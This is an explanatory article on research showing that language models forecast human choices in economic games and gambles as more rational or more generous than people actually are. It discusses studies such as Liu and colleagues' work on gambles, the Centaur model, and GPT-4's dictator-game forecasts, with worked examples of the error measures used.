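# Why language models predict people to be more rational and generous than they are

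## What is being predicted, and what counts as too rational or too generous

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to produce more. Because much of that text is about people, social scientists have begun using the models to predict the results of experiments or to respond in place of human participants. The predictions often match the broad pattern of human behavior but err in a consistent direction. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) uses the instructions from 94 experiments with the standard dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. The human participants gave away 30.6% on average, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, predicted 42.4%.

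Social scientists distinguish descriptive accounts, which state how people do act, from normative ones, which state how people should act according to a theory or a social norm. GPT-4's forecast overestimated how generous people were. This kind of error, in which a prediction is closer to a standard of how people should act than their actual behavior is, is an idealization. The standard can be rationality or concern for others, and treating these two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

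### Prediction, simulation and play

Researchers give models three tasks in these studies. In prediction, the model states what people will choose. For example, Capraro and colleagues showed GPT-4 the original instructions of each experiment, asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country facing the same decision, and had it estimate how many would make each choice. In simulation, the model answers as a given person, such as a retired teacher with a stated income and political views. In play, the model reads the rules and makes its own choice, and the prompt names no person.

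A result about one of these jobs does not necessarily hold for the others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out that a model which played a game exactly as theory prescribes would predict people badly, because people systematically depart from the theory. A model could also give away half its money when it plays and still correctly predict that most people would not.

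Even a small change in the prompt, from playing a game to simulating a person playing it, can change a model's choices. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models make offers in a bargaining game under two prompts, which differed only by a sentence telling the model to imitate human behavior. That sentence raised the offers of seven models. Most of the seven were already offering more than people do, so Polachek and colleagues interpret the change as sensitivity to wording rather than knowledge of how people behave.

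A single model's predictions about people can also differ from how it behaves when it simulates them. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the trust game, in which a first player sends some part of $10 to a second player, the experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. They asked three Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send. Then they had the same models act out 50 invented people, and compared how the amounts ranked in the predictions and in the role-play. The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0 to 0.83 depending on the model and on how the researchers put the question. These models are old, and the researchers suggest that models with longer reasoning may be more consistent.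 Still, the result is a reason not to infer a model's beliefs about people from its role-play.

### The games and their solutions

The simplest case involves no other person. Suppose someone must choose between two gambles, an example that Shapira and colleagues give. One pays $10 with a probability of 60% and $2 otherwise. The other pays $7 with a probability of 80% and $1 otherwise. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

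- first gamble: 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $2 = $6.80
- second gamble: 0.8 × $7 + 0.2 × $1 = $5.80

By the standard of expected value the first gamble is the rational choice, whatever people in fact prefer.

In a game, a player's best choice may depend on what someone else does, so expected value alone does not determine it. The usual standard is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The solutions below also assume that every player cares only about their own money.

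In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who must accept the result. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution of human choices, about 35% of dictators kept everything and about 26% gave exactly half. An earlier meta-analysis of 616 dictator experiments, which they cite, put average giving at 28.3%, close to their own 30.6%. The game appeals to researchers because the dictator doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so the choice depends only on preferences.

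In the ultimatum game, the second player, the responder, can refuse the proposed split, and then both players get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. Economists call this solution a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats a player would have no interest in carrying out. Real proposers offer far more. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. Polachek and colleagues note that responders often turn down offers below 20%. Part of what looks like generosity in this game is therefore caution, and a selfish proposer who knew how people respond might well offer 40%.

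In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For example, both might get 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and a lone cooperator gets 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 12 points instead of 10. If the other player defects, defecting earns 5 instead of 2. Each player therefore does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In experiments, people cooperate a little under half the time on average, with rates in single studies ranging from about 5% to 97%. The payoffs explain some of that range. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 studies and found that in games played only once, the risk of being the lone cooperator best explained how cooperation varied. Cooperation therefore reflects beliefs about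 the other player as well as goodwill, unlike giving in the dictator game.

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and so on down to zero, which is the equilibrium. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first-round guesses averaged about 37 and hardly anyone chose zero. The winning number in such a group is about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would lose to one who had a fair idea of how far other people reason.

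### Two standards that can pull apart

A self-interested dictator gives nothing, so GPT-4's forecast of 42.4% is further from economic rationality than the behavior it was meant to predict. The forecast errs toward a moral norm, roughly that of sharing equally. It therefore idealizes people by that moral standard while making them look less economically rational than they are.

| Decision | Error toward the rational choice | Error toward the prosocial choice |
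|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | Too many people take the higher expected value | Does not arise |
| Dictator game | Too little giving | Too much giving |
| Ultimatum game, offers | Offers too low | Offers too high |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Too little cooperation | Too much cooperation |
| Number-guessing game | Guesses too low | Does not arise |

(A prosocial choice is one that benefits others at a cost to the chooser.)

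Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that when models play the game themselves, some stay close to the rational benchmark, some resemble human players, and some offer the other side more than half. If one model predicted that people make far lower offers than they do, and another predicted far higher ones, both would be idealizing people, but the average of their predictions could look accurate.

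The table makes both standards look firmer than they are. Rationality in these games means maximizing one's own payoff, and the philosopher of science Jiménez-Buedo (2026) calls this definition narrow in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. A dictator who values fairness and gives away half has made no mistake in reasoning. The prosocial standard is even less firm. Jiménez-Buedo argues that researchers seldom define what giving in these games is supposed to measure, and the evidence supports her. Dictators give less when they can conceal their choice, and even less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Some of them seem to be doing what they think the situation calls for rather than acting out of altruism.

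How people behave in these experiments also depends on who they are. Jiménez-Buedo recounts that among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, ultimatum game offers were often as low as 20% and responders almost never refused them. A forecast of 40% would be about right for the pooled experiments but much too generous for the Machiguenga. Anyone who claims that a forecast idealizes people therefore needs to specify the standard and which people the forecast is compared with.

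### Measuring the error

The choice of statistic matters almost as much. The signed error is the predicted value minus the human value, so a positive number means the forecast was too high. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences. Squaring gives large errors much more weight and removes their direction. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together along a straight line.

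Take four invented dictator games in which people give 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% of the money, and three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts (%) | Mean signed error | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27, 37, 47, 57 | +12 | 144 | 1.00 |
| B | 27, 13, 47, 33 | 0 | 144 | 0.48 |
| C | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 125 | undefined |

Forecaster A is 12 points too high every time, yet A's predictions correlate perfectly with the truth. Forecaster B is also wrong by 12 points in every game, but B's errors average zero. The two have the same mean squared error, which is the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. A's comes entirely from the first part and B's entirely from the second. Forecaster C has the lowest mean squared error of the three, despite missing all the differences between the games.

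Only the signed error shows that A idealizes people, which matters when reading the literature. Shapira and colleagues, for example, score their models by correlation. Correlation can show which of two models tracks human choices better, but it would not change if a model overestimated generosity by the same amount every time.

The statistics also give conflicting results in real data. When Mannekote and colleagues asked three models for dollar amounts in the trust game, each model ranked the levels of openness by amount given in the same order as its own later role-play did, a rank correlation of 1. But the share of the variation in giving that the models attributed to openness was off by more than 50 percentage points.

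An average can mislead in the other direction. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had three small open models play 121 two-person games that visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had already played. Despite the title, this is play in the sense used above, since the prompts described no particular person. People cooperated 48% of the time, the model Llama 40% and the model Qwen 57%, so on average the two models look about equally far from people. But comparing each model with both people and the Nash equilibrium, game by game, showed that Llama's choices followed the human pattern while Qwen's followed the equilibrium.

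### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Typically, the model first learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training follows, in which people rate or compare answers and developers adjust the model toward the ones that score well. Often a second model, trained to reproduce the raters' judgments, supplies most of the scores. Shapira and colleagues call a model that has been through this process "aligned", though "post-trained" is more neutral. Capraro and colleagues used a post-trained version of GPT-4.

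Each stage of training could make a model idealize people. Written text may mix norms with facts, so that a model trained on it learns how people are supposed to behave along with how they do. Alternatively, preference training may be the cause. Raters tend to approve of cooperative and fair answers, and a model trained to give such answers might predict the same conduct from other people. Capraro and colleagues raised both possibilities for GPT-4 and could not decide between them. To separate the two, researchers need to test a base model and its post-trained version on the same human decisions, but they generally can't access the base versions of closed commercial models.

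## Forecasting which gamble people will choose

Expected value is the only standard for choices between gambles. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used such choices to test how rationally language models predict people will choose. The human data came from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems that each asked people to pick one of two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the dataset records the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues excluded problems that hid the probabilities or gave people no feedback, leaving 9,831.

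The study tested five models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model did three tasks. It predicted which gamble a person would choose, estimated what percentage of a group would choose each gamble, and chose a gamble itself. Liu and colleagues call the third task simulation, but its prompt doesn't describe a person to simulate.

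Each task had two versions of the prompt, one requiring the model to answer at once and one asking it to think step by step first, a technique called chain-of-thought. To save money, the researchers ran Claude 3 Opus only on the first task and only with chain-of-thought.

### One gamble by hand

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, give an example from the same kind of data. Option A pays $27 for certain. Option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. The expected values are:

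- option A: 1 × $27 = $27.00
- option B: 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70

Option B pays $4.70 more on average than the sure amount, so it is the rational choice, but nine times out of ten it pays $2 less. About 71% of people chose B in what appears to be the same problem.

A forecaster who relies on expected value alone will predict that everyone chooses B. B is the more popular option, but the forecast idealizes people by ignoring the 29% who preferred the certain $27. Its signed error is +29 percentage points, and its squared error is 0.29², or about 0.08.

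In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how such departures from expected value also depend on whether money is won or lost. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain but avoid them when a gain is likely. With losses the pattern reverses, and people tend to avoid a small chance of a loss but gamble to escape a probable one. Textbooks and papers describe this pattern at length, so language models have had plenty of opportunity to learn it.

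### What the models forecast

The table shows the results of the first task. The correlations are rank correlations, which in these data are almost the same as Pearson correlations.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people | Mean squared error against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.197 |
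| Llama 3 70B | No | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | No | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.164 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational rule of picking the gamble with the highest expected value. With chain-of-thought, every model's forecasts followed that rule more closely than people did, and the two OpenAI models' forecasts followed it almost completely.

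Without chain-of-thought, the forecasts were less rational, but not because they better reflected how people make decisions. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of decision-making to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which most answers treated probabilities accurately, as a rational chooser would, and a minority ignored them altogether. People instead tend to distort probabilities.

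GPT-4o's own choices were almost as rational as its forecasts. When it chose between gambles using chain-of-thought, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the highest expected value and 0.61 with what people chose. For its forecasts of other people, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.61. These results suggest that GPT-4o predicted people would choose much as it did.

The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Taken literally, that goal is a good reason to calculate expected values. When Liu and colleagues varied the age and sex of the imagined person, GPT-4o's correlation with the rational rule stayed at 0.96 or above. But they report no version without the stated goal, so some of the error could come from following the instructions.

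The prompt also described a bonus of 10% of the winnings, with negative results counting as zero. This makes expected value a doubtful standard for gambles with losses. Suppose one option wins $20 or loses $30 with equal probability, and the other pays nothing. The first has an expected value of −$5, so it is the worse choice by that standard. But it pays a $2 bonus half the time and nothing otherwise, so a person who wanted as much money as possible would take it.

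### Whether 0.94 and 0.48 are comparable

In trial runs with chain-of-thought, the models gave the same answer every time, so Liu and colleagues collected one answer per problem. This made each forecast either 0% or 100%, while the human data are shares that can fall anywhere in between. The rational rule also gives only 0% or 100%, so it is much easier for these forecasts to match the rule than the human data.

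In an invented set of four problems, the rule favors B in two, where 90% and 60% of people choose B, and A in the other two, where 40% and 10% choose B. The majority follows the rule every time, yet the correlation between the rule and the share of people choosing B is only 0.86. So, as the paper describes the data, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.94 and the human correlation of 0.48 are not directly comparable.

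The published figures suggest that the human correlation may in fact be based on the majority choice in each problem. When two lists of yes-or-no answers each split about evenly, their correlation is 1 minus twice the proportion of disagreements, which is also their mean squared error. The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.258 between the human choices and the rational rule, and 1 − 2 × 0.258 is 0.484, almost exactly the reported correlation of 0.4835. If Liu and colleagues did use majority choices, most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems, whereas GPT-4o predicted that choice in about 97%. Using majorities would make the comparison fairer, but it would treat a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%.

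The all-or-nothing format also explains an odd result for GPT-4-Turbo. Chain-of-thought improved its correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.64 but worsened its squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The same happened with the two Llama models. Without chain-of-thought, Liu and colleagues had asked these three models each question 15 to 33 times, so the averaged forecasts could take intermediate values. GPT-4o gave a single answer per problem in both conditions, and chain-of-thought improved both of its measures. Reasoning seems to have helped the models identify the more popular gamble, while the single answer exaggerated its popularity.

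A rough calculation shows how much the exaggeration matters. If the forecasts and the human shares have the same average, then

mean squared error = f² + h² − 2rfh

where f is the standard deviation of the forecasts, h is the standard deviation of the human shares, and r is their Pearson correlation. For all-or-nothing forecasts that split evenly, f is 0.5. GPT-4-Turbo's figures with chain-of-thought then imply that h is about 0.22. (The equation has a second solution, 0.41, which does not fit the other models' figures.) If GPT-4-Turbo had forecast 64% and 36% wherever it forecast 100% and 0%, its correlation with people would have been the same, but its squared error would have dropped from 0.16 to about 0.03. A forecaster who answered 50% to every problem would have scored about 0.05, better than any of the five models.

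In the second task, the models could estimate any percentage, rather than only 0% or 100%. GPT-4o's estimates with chain-of-thought still had a correlation of 0.85 with the rational rule, so it still leaned toward expected value, though less strongly. Its squared error against people fell from 0.164 in the first task to 0.128, and its correlation with people fell slightly, to 0.58. The error was more than double that of answering 50% every time, which suggests that many of the estimates were too extreme. Liu and colleagues do not report signed errors, so the results do not show by how many percentage points the models overestimated the rational choice.

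### Inferring what people like from what they choose

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of reasoning, from a choice back to the preferences behind it. They adapted an experiment that Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items. Each chosen group contained an item X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The items were candies in one version and electric shocks in the other.

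The standard theory of such inferences begins with a rule for how people choose. Each item has a utility, meaning its value to the person, and the utility of a group is the sum of the utilities of its items. If U_j is the utility of group j, the probability of choosing it is

P(choose j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all the available groups. Better groups are more likely to be chosen, but mistakes remain possible. An observer who believes this rule can reverse it with Bayes' rule:

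P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice)

Suppose each candy is worth either 0 or 2 to the person, and the observer initially thinks both values are equally likely. If the person has only one bag to choose from, the observer learns nothing from the choice, so the probability that X is worth 2 stays at 50%.

If the person picks a bag containing X over a bag containing A, the observer must consider four cases. The rule gives a probability of 50% for this choice when both candies are worth 2, 88% when only X is, 12% when only A is, and 50% when neither is. The updated probability that X is worth 2 is therefore

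(0.50 + 0.88) / (0.50 + 0.88 + 0.12 + 0.50) = 69%

If the person gives up both A and B to get X, the same calculation gives 73%, because giving up more is stronger evidence.

With electric shocks worth 0 or −2, the extra item has the opposite effect. If someone chooses shock X over shock A, X is 69% likely to be the harmless kind. If they choose X over A and B together, the probability is only 62%, because most people would rather have one shock than two, whatever they think of X.

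Jern and colleagues found that people's rankings followed this theory closely. They compared the rankings with two measures of preference, the expected utility of X after the update and the probability that X has the highest utility of all the items. Both measures had a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings for candies. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare the choices two at a time and ranked them by the number of comparisons each one won. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks with chain-of-thought, and at 0.65 and 0.51 without it. In the shock version, GPT-4o was closer to people than to either rational measure, so its inferences may share some human shortcuts that the theory leaves out.

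Liu and colleagues conclude that people expect one another to act rationally, and that models' predictions reflect the same expectation. This could explain why a model's imitation of a person can seem convincing even when it is wrong about what people do. Readers who also expect others to be rational won't notice the error.

This argument's weak point is that "rational" means something different in each experiment. The candy choices involve no probabilities. An observer can infer that someone likes what they picked just by assuming that people usually choose what they like. The same observer could still expect most people to prefer a certain $27 to a gamble with a higher expected value. So the fact that GPT-4o and people agree about candies doesn't show that people would make its mistakes about gambles.

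A direct test would ask people to forecast others' choices between the same gambles, as researchers have done for giving in the dictator game. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such forecasts, but they cite David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people predict others to be closer to risk neutrality, or caring only about expected value, than they really are. The models err in the same direction. But Faro and Rottenstreich's participants still expected others to avoid risks in the situations where people do avoid them, only less strongly. GPT-4o's forecasts with chain-of-thought reflected almost no such preferences.

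### Missing knowledge or a default

GPT-4o may mispredict which gamble people will choose because it hasn't learned how people make these choices, or because it has learned this but defaults to expected value when a question looks like arithmetic. A better prompt might correct the default but could not supply missing knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices, and the results support the second explanation. With chain-of-thought, the correlation of its forecasts with the highest expected value fell to 0.87, compared with 0.96 or more for the human profiles. The monkey forecasts also matched real people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.53 to 0.55 for the forecasts about people. Random mistakes would have made the match worse, so GPT-4o could evidently produce some of the departures from expected value that people show, but it did not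 apply them when the prompt described a person.

A model's own choices also change easily when the prompt contains information about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Although the summaries described loss aversion as a bias, the models adopted it, and did so more strongly when the research reported a stronger effect.

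This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so the statement doesn't imply that people like Tenits more. The models still favored Tenits. They copied what the prompt reported about people without working out what it meant. A model that does this could reproduce human behavior it had never learned about.

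#### Training on human choices

Zhu and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by training on choices13k. They used a small version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each problem the model wrote out its reasoning and then estimated the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. It did this 12 times per problem, and each attempt earned a reward of

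1 − |forecast share − human share|

plus a small bonus for the correct format. Training then made the reasoning that led to above-average rewards more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores rather than from examples to copy.

On 1,462 problems not used in training, the mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.015. In earlier work, a version of prospect theory that includes a neural network had scored 0.020, and the best specialized model had scored 0.011. Training Qwen to output the human percentages without any reasoning worked equally well.

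Even before training, the small Qwen model had about half the squared error of GPT-4o's percentage estimates. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of problems. But Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as a psychological theorist and did not say that people were trying to maximize their dollars. Qwen's lower error with this prompt again suggests that wording accounts for part of GPT-4o's error.

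The trained model still calculated expected values, but it learned to use them as a starting point and adjust for what people tend to dislike. Expected value and risk aversion appeared most often in its reasoning. Loss aversion and the certainty effect, a special liking for guaranteed outcomes, appeared noticeably less often.

To find out whether the written reasoning affected the forecasts, Zhu and colleagues exchanged it between the two versions of the model:

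| Model making the forecast | With its own reasoning | With the other version's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| After training | 0.015 | 0.070 |

(The numbers are mean squared errors against people.)

The untrained model forecast well when given good reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the original model already contained psychological theories of risky choice, and that reinforcement learning led it to use the relevant ones. This result fits their explanation but does not prove it. The researchers removed the final percentages from the reasoning before giving it to the untrained model, but an argument that most people will choose B by a modest margin already contains most of the forecast.

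Another of their experiments counts against the account more directly. They replaced the human data with an invented rule under which people prefer whichever gamble has fewer possible outcomes, regardless of the money. The model learned this too, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. People don't actually choose this way, so the model didn't need prior knowledge of their behavior to learn the rule. A large drop in error after training therefore shows that a model can learn to predict a pattern, but not whether it already knew the pattern.

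#### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a far wider range of behavior. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including choices13k. The training left the original model unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of its size. The journal version appeared in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

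Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made. Lower is better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.693. On choices13k, Centaur scored 0.427, the original Llama 0.534 and prospect theory 0.656. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 65%, 59% and 52% for the choice a person made. Other versions of Llama, which developers had trained further for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning, did no better than the original across Psych-101, so Centaur's improvement came from the human data rather than from extra training in general.

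However, much of the gain on gambles came from observing the individual. Centaur normally receives a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can use that person's habits. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each choice independently, it only matched the specialized psychological models. Knowing that someone has avoided risk five times in a row helps predict their next choice, but Liu and colleagues had their models forecast how people in general respond to a gamble.

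Researchers disagree about how well Centaur's training carries over to new situations. Binz and colleagues found that it improved predictions in several kinds of experiment not in Psych-101, including logical reasoning and economic games. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. In this test, people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. In a separate learning task, Centaur predicted the next choice well but behaved much less like a person when generating a whole series of choices. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Centaur performed near chance on a new evidence-gathering task, no better than comparable Llama models and far from the human participants.

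Training on human data can therefore correct the error on familiar kinds of problem, but the correction does not reliably extend to others. If the models fully understood human choice and merely failed to use that understanding, training on 160 experiments should have transferred more widely. The monkey forecasts show that some of the error in Liu and colleagues' study came from a default assumption, but the models probably also lacked some of the relevant knowledge.

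### Newer reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer, especially on mathematics. If chain-of-thought pushed GPT-4o toward expected value, such training might push newer models further. The 2026 studies of choice under risk mostly examine the models' own choices, so they do not directly show what these models would forecast for people. They are still relevant because GPT-4o's forecasts were very similar to its own choices.

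Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the wording and the explanation they asked for. The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with those of an ideal expected-value maximizer at between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

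The human figure is low partly because Ge and colleagues selected gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, so it is not comparable to the 0.48 from choices13k. The conversational models were not good substitutes for people either. The highest correlation with human choices among the leading models was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Several open models come in versions that differ mainly in their training, so Ge and colleagues could look for the cause by comparing them. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the reasoning group, and other differences in training seemed to matter little. For instance, the mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 7B was far closer to expected value than the ordinary version and somewhat less similar to people.

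Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same tendency when they switched models' reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, models were more consistent and closer to maximizing expected value. A small Qwen 3 model treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little loss aversion. It did not become fully rational, though. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds, as people often do.

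*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides figures for some later models, which chose between a gamble and a sure option.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | When it was lower | When the two were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
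| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

GPT-5.2 almost always followed expected value. The last column shows that it also favored the sure option, but only when this didn't lower the average payoff. Many people would pay for certainty, like the 29% who turned down an extra $4.70 in the earlier example.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that better models are not always more rational. They gave several generations of models classic questions from psychology. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, larger and more advanced models were more often correct, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. On questions about preferences, more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human response to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

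These models date from 2023 and 2024, before long reasoning became common. The questions are also famous. One of them, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, presents the same final amounts of money as gains and then as losses. Most people choose the safe option in the first case and the risky one in the second. A larger model is more likely to have memorized the published answer, so it may give that answer without having a general human-like attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles that resembled the classic ones to reduce this problem.

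They also found that the format of the information matters. In some trials they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of payoffs from 20 or 100 earlier rounds, so a model had to estimate the odds from experience. Every leading model then moved away from expected value and toward the human choices. The shift was large for conversational models but small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. People, by contrast, chose more rationally when they saw the list.

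## Forecasting how much people give away in the dictator game

Unlike the gambles, the dictator game also involves concern for others. GPT-4 overestimated giving on average, forecasting 42.4% when people actually gave 30.6%, but this average combines overestimates and underestimates.

### How the benchmark was built

Capraro and colleagues wanted the exact instructions participants had read, so they searched the literature and posted requests on two forums for behavioral researchers. They included unpublished studies because journals tend to favor striking results. In their preprint, they report 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles, covering experiments in 12 countries. Of these, 94 describe the standard game. In another 8, the dictator can also take money from the other player, and in the remaining 6, the dictator must give either everything or nothing.

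The researchers gave each set to GPT-4 with the question about 1,000 people and asked for a margin of error for each estimate. They deleted every conversation before starting the next, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. They took the human results from the articles or from the experimenters. If an article showed only a histogram, they measured the heights of its bars in an image editor.

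To compare the two, they converted each reply into 11 steps, from giving 0% to giving 100%. When GPT-4 put several steps into one group, such as "more than half", they divided the people in that group evenly among those steps.

The researchers also tried Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with little success. Bard confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game, and its estimates did not add up to 1,000 people even after they corrected it repeatedly. All the useful results therefore come from OpenAI's models.

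*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) is the final version of the preprint. It has 106 sets of instructions and adds GPT-4o. The preprint's table of experiments also has 106 rows, so the new total may just correct a miscount. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. The published abstract omits the preprint abstract's claim that GPT-4 also underestimates aversion to inequality, which here means the share of people who split the money equally. The detailed figures below come from the preprint and concern GPT-4.

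### Too many people giving everything

For 41 of the standard experiments, Capraro and colleagues could compare the whole distribution of choices.

| Amount given | People | GPT-4's forecast | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% | −12.4 |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% | +13.1 |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% | +9.5 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the sizes of the clusters wrong. It overestimated average giving, yet it predicted fewer equal splits, the fairest choice by the usual norm, than people actually made. The excess generosity came largely from people giving away all their money. GPT-4 predicted about 13 too many of them per 100 people, which by itself raises average giving by 13 points. The missing equal splits lower the average by about 5 points.

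It is less certain that GPT-4 predicts too few equal splits than that it predicts too many people giving everything away. Elsewhere in the preprint, its average forecast for an equal split is 23.6%, close to the human share of 25.9%. This figure apparently differs because it covers all 94 standard games instead of only the 41 with full distributions.

GPT-4 was also poor at predicting in which experiments people would give more. The preprint lists the average gift and average forecast for each experiment, and the correlation between them works out at about −0.03 across the 93 standard games. In one American experiment, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 17.5% of the money, and they gave 59.6%. In a Spanish one, it predicted 52.5% and they gave 12.0%.

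GPT-4's forecasts typically missed by about 20 percentage points (root mean squared error). Always guessing 28.3%, the average in the older meta-analysis of dictator games, would have given a typical miss of about 9 points. Lowering all of GPT-4's forecasts by 12 points would remove the average overestimate but still leave a typical miss of about 16. Some of the remaining error may be chance, since GPT-4 gave only one forecast for each standard game.

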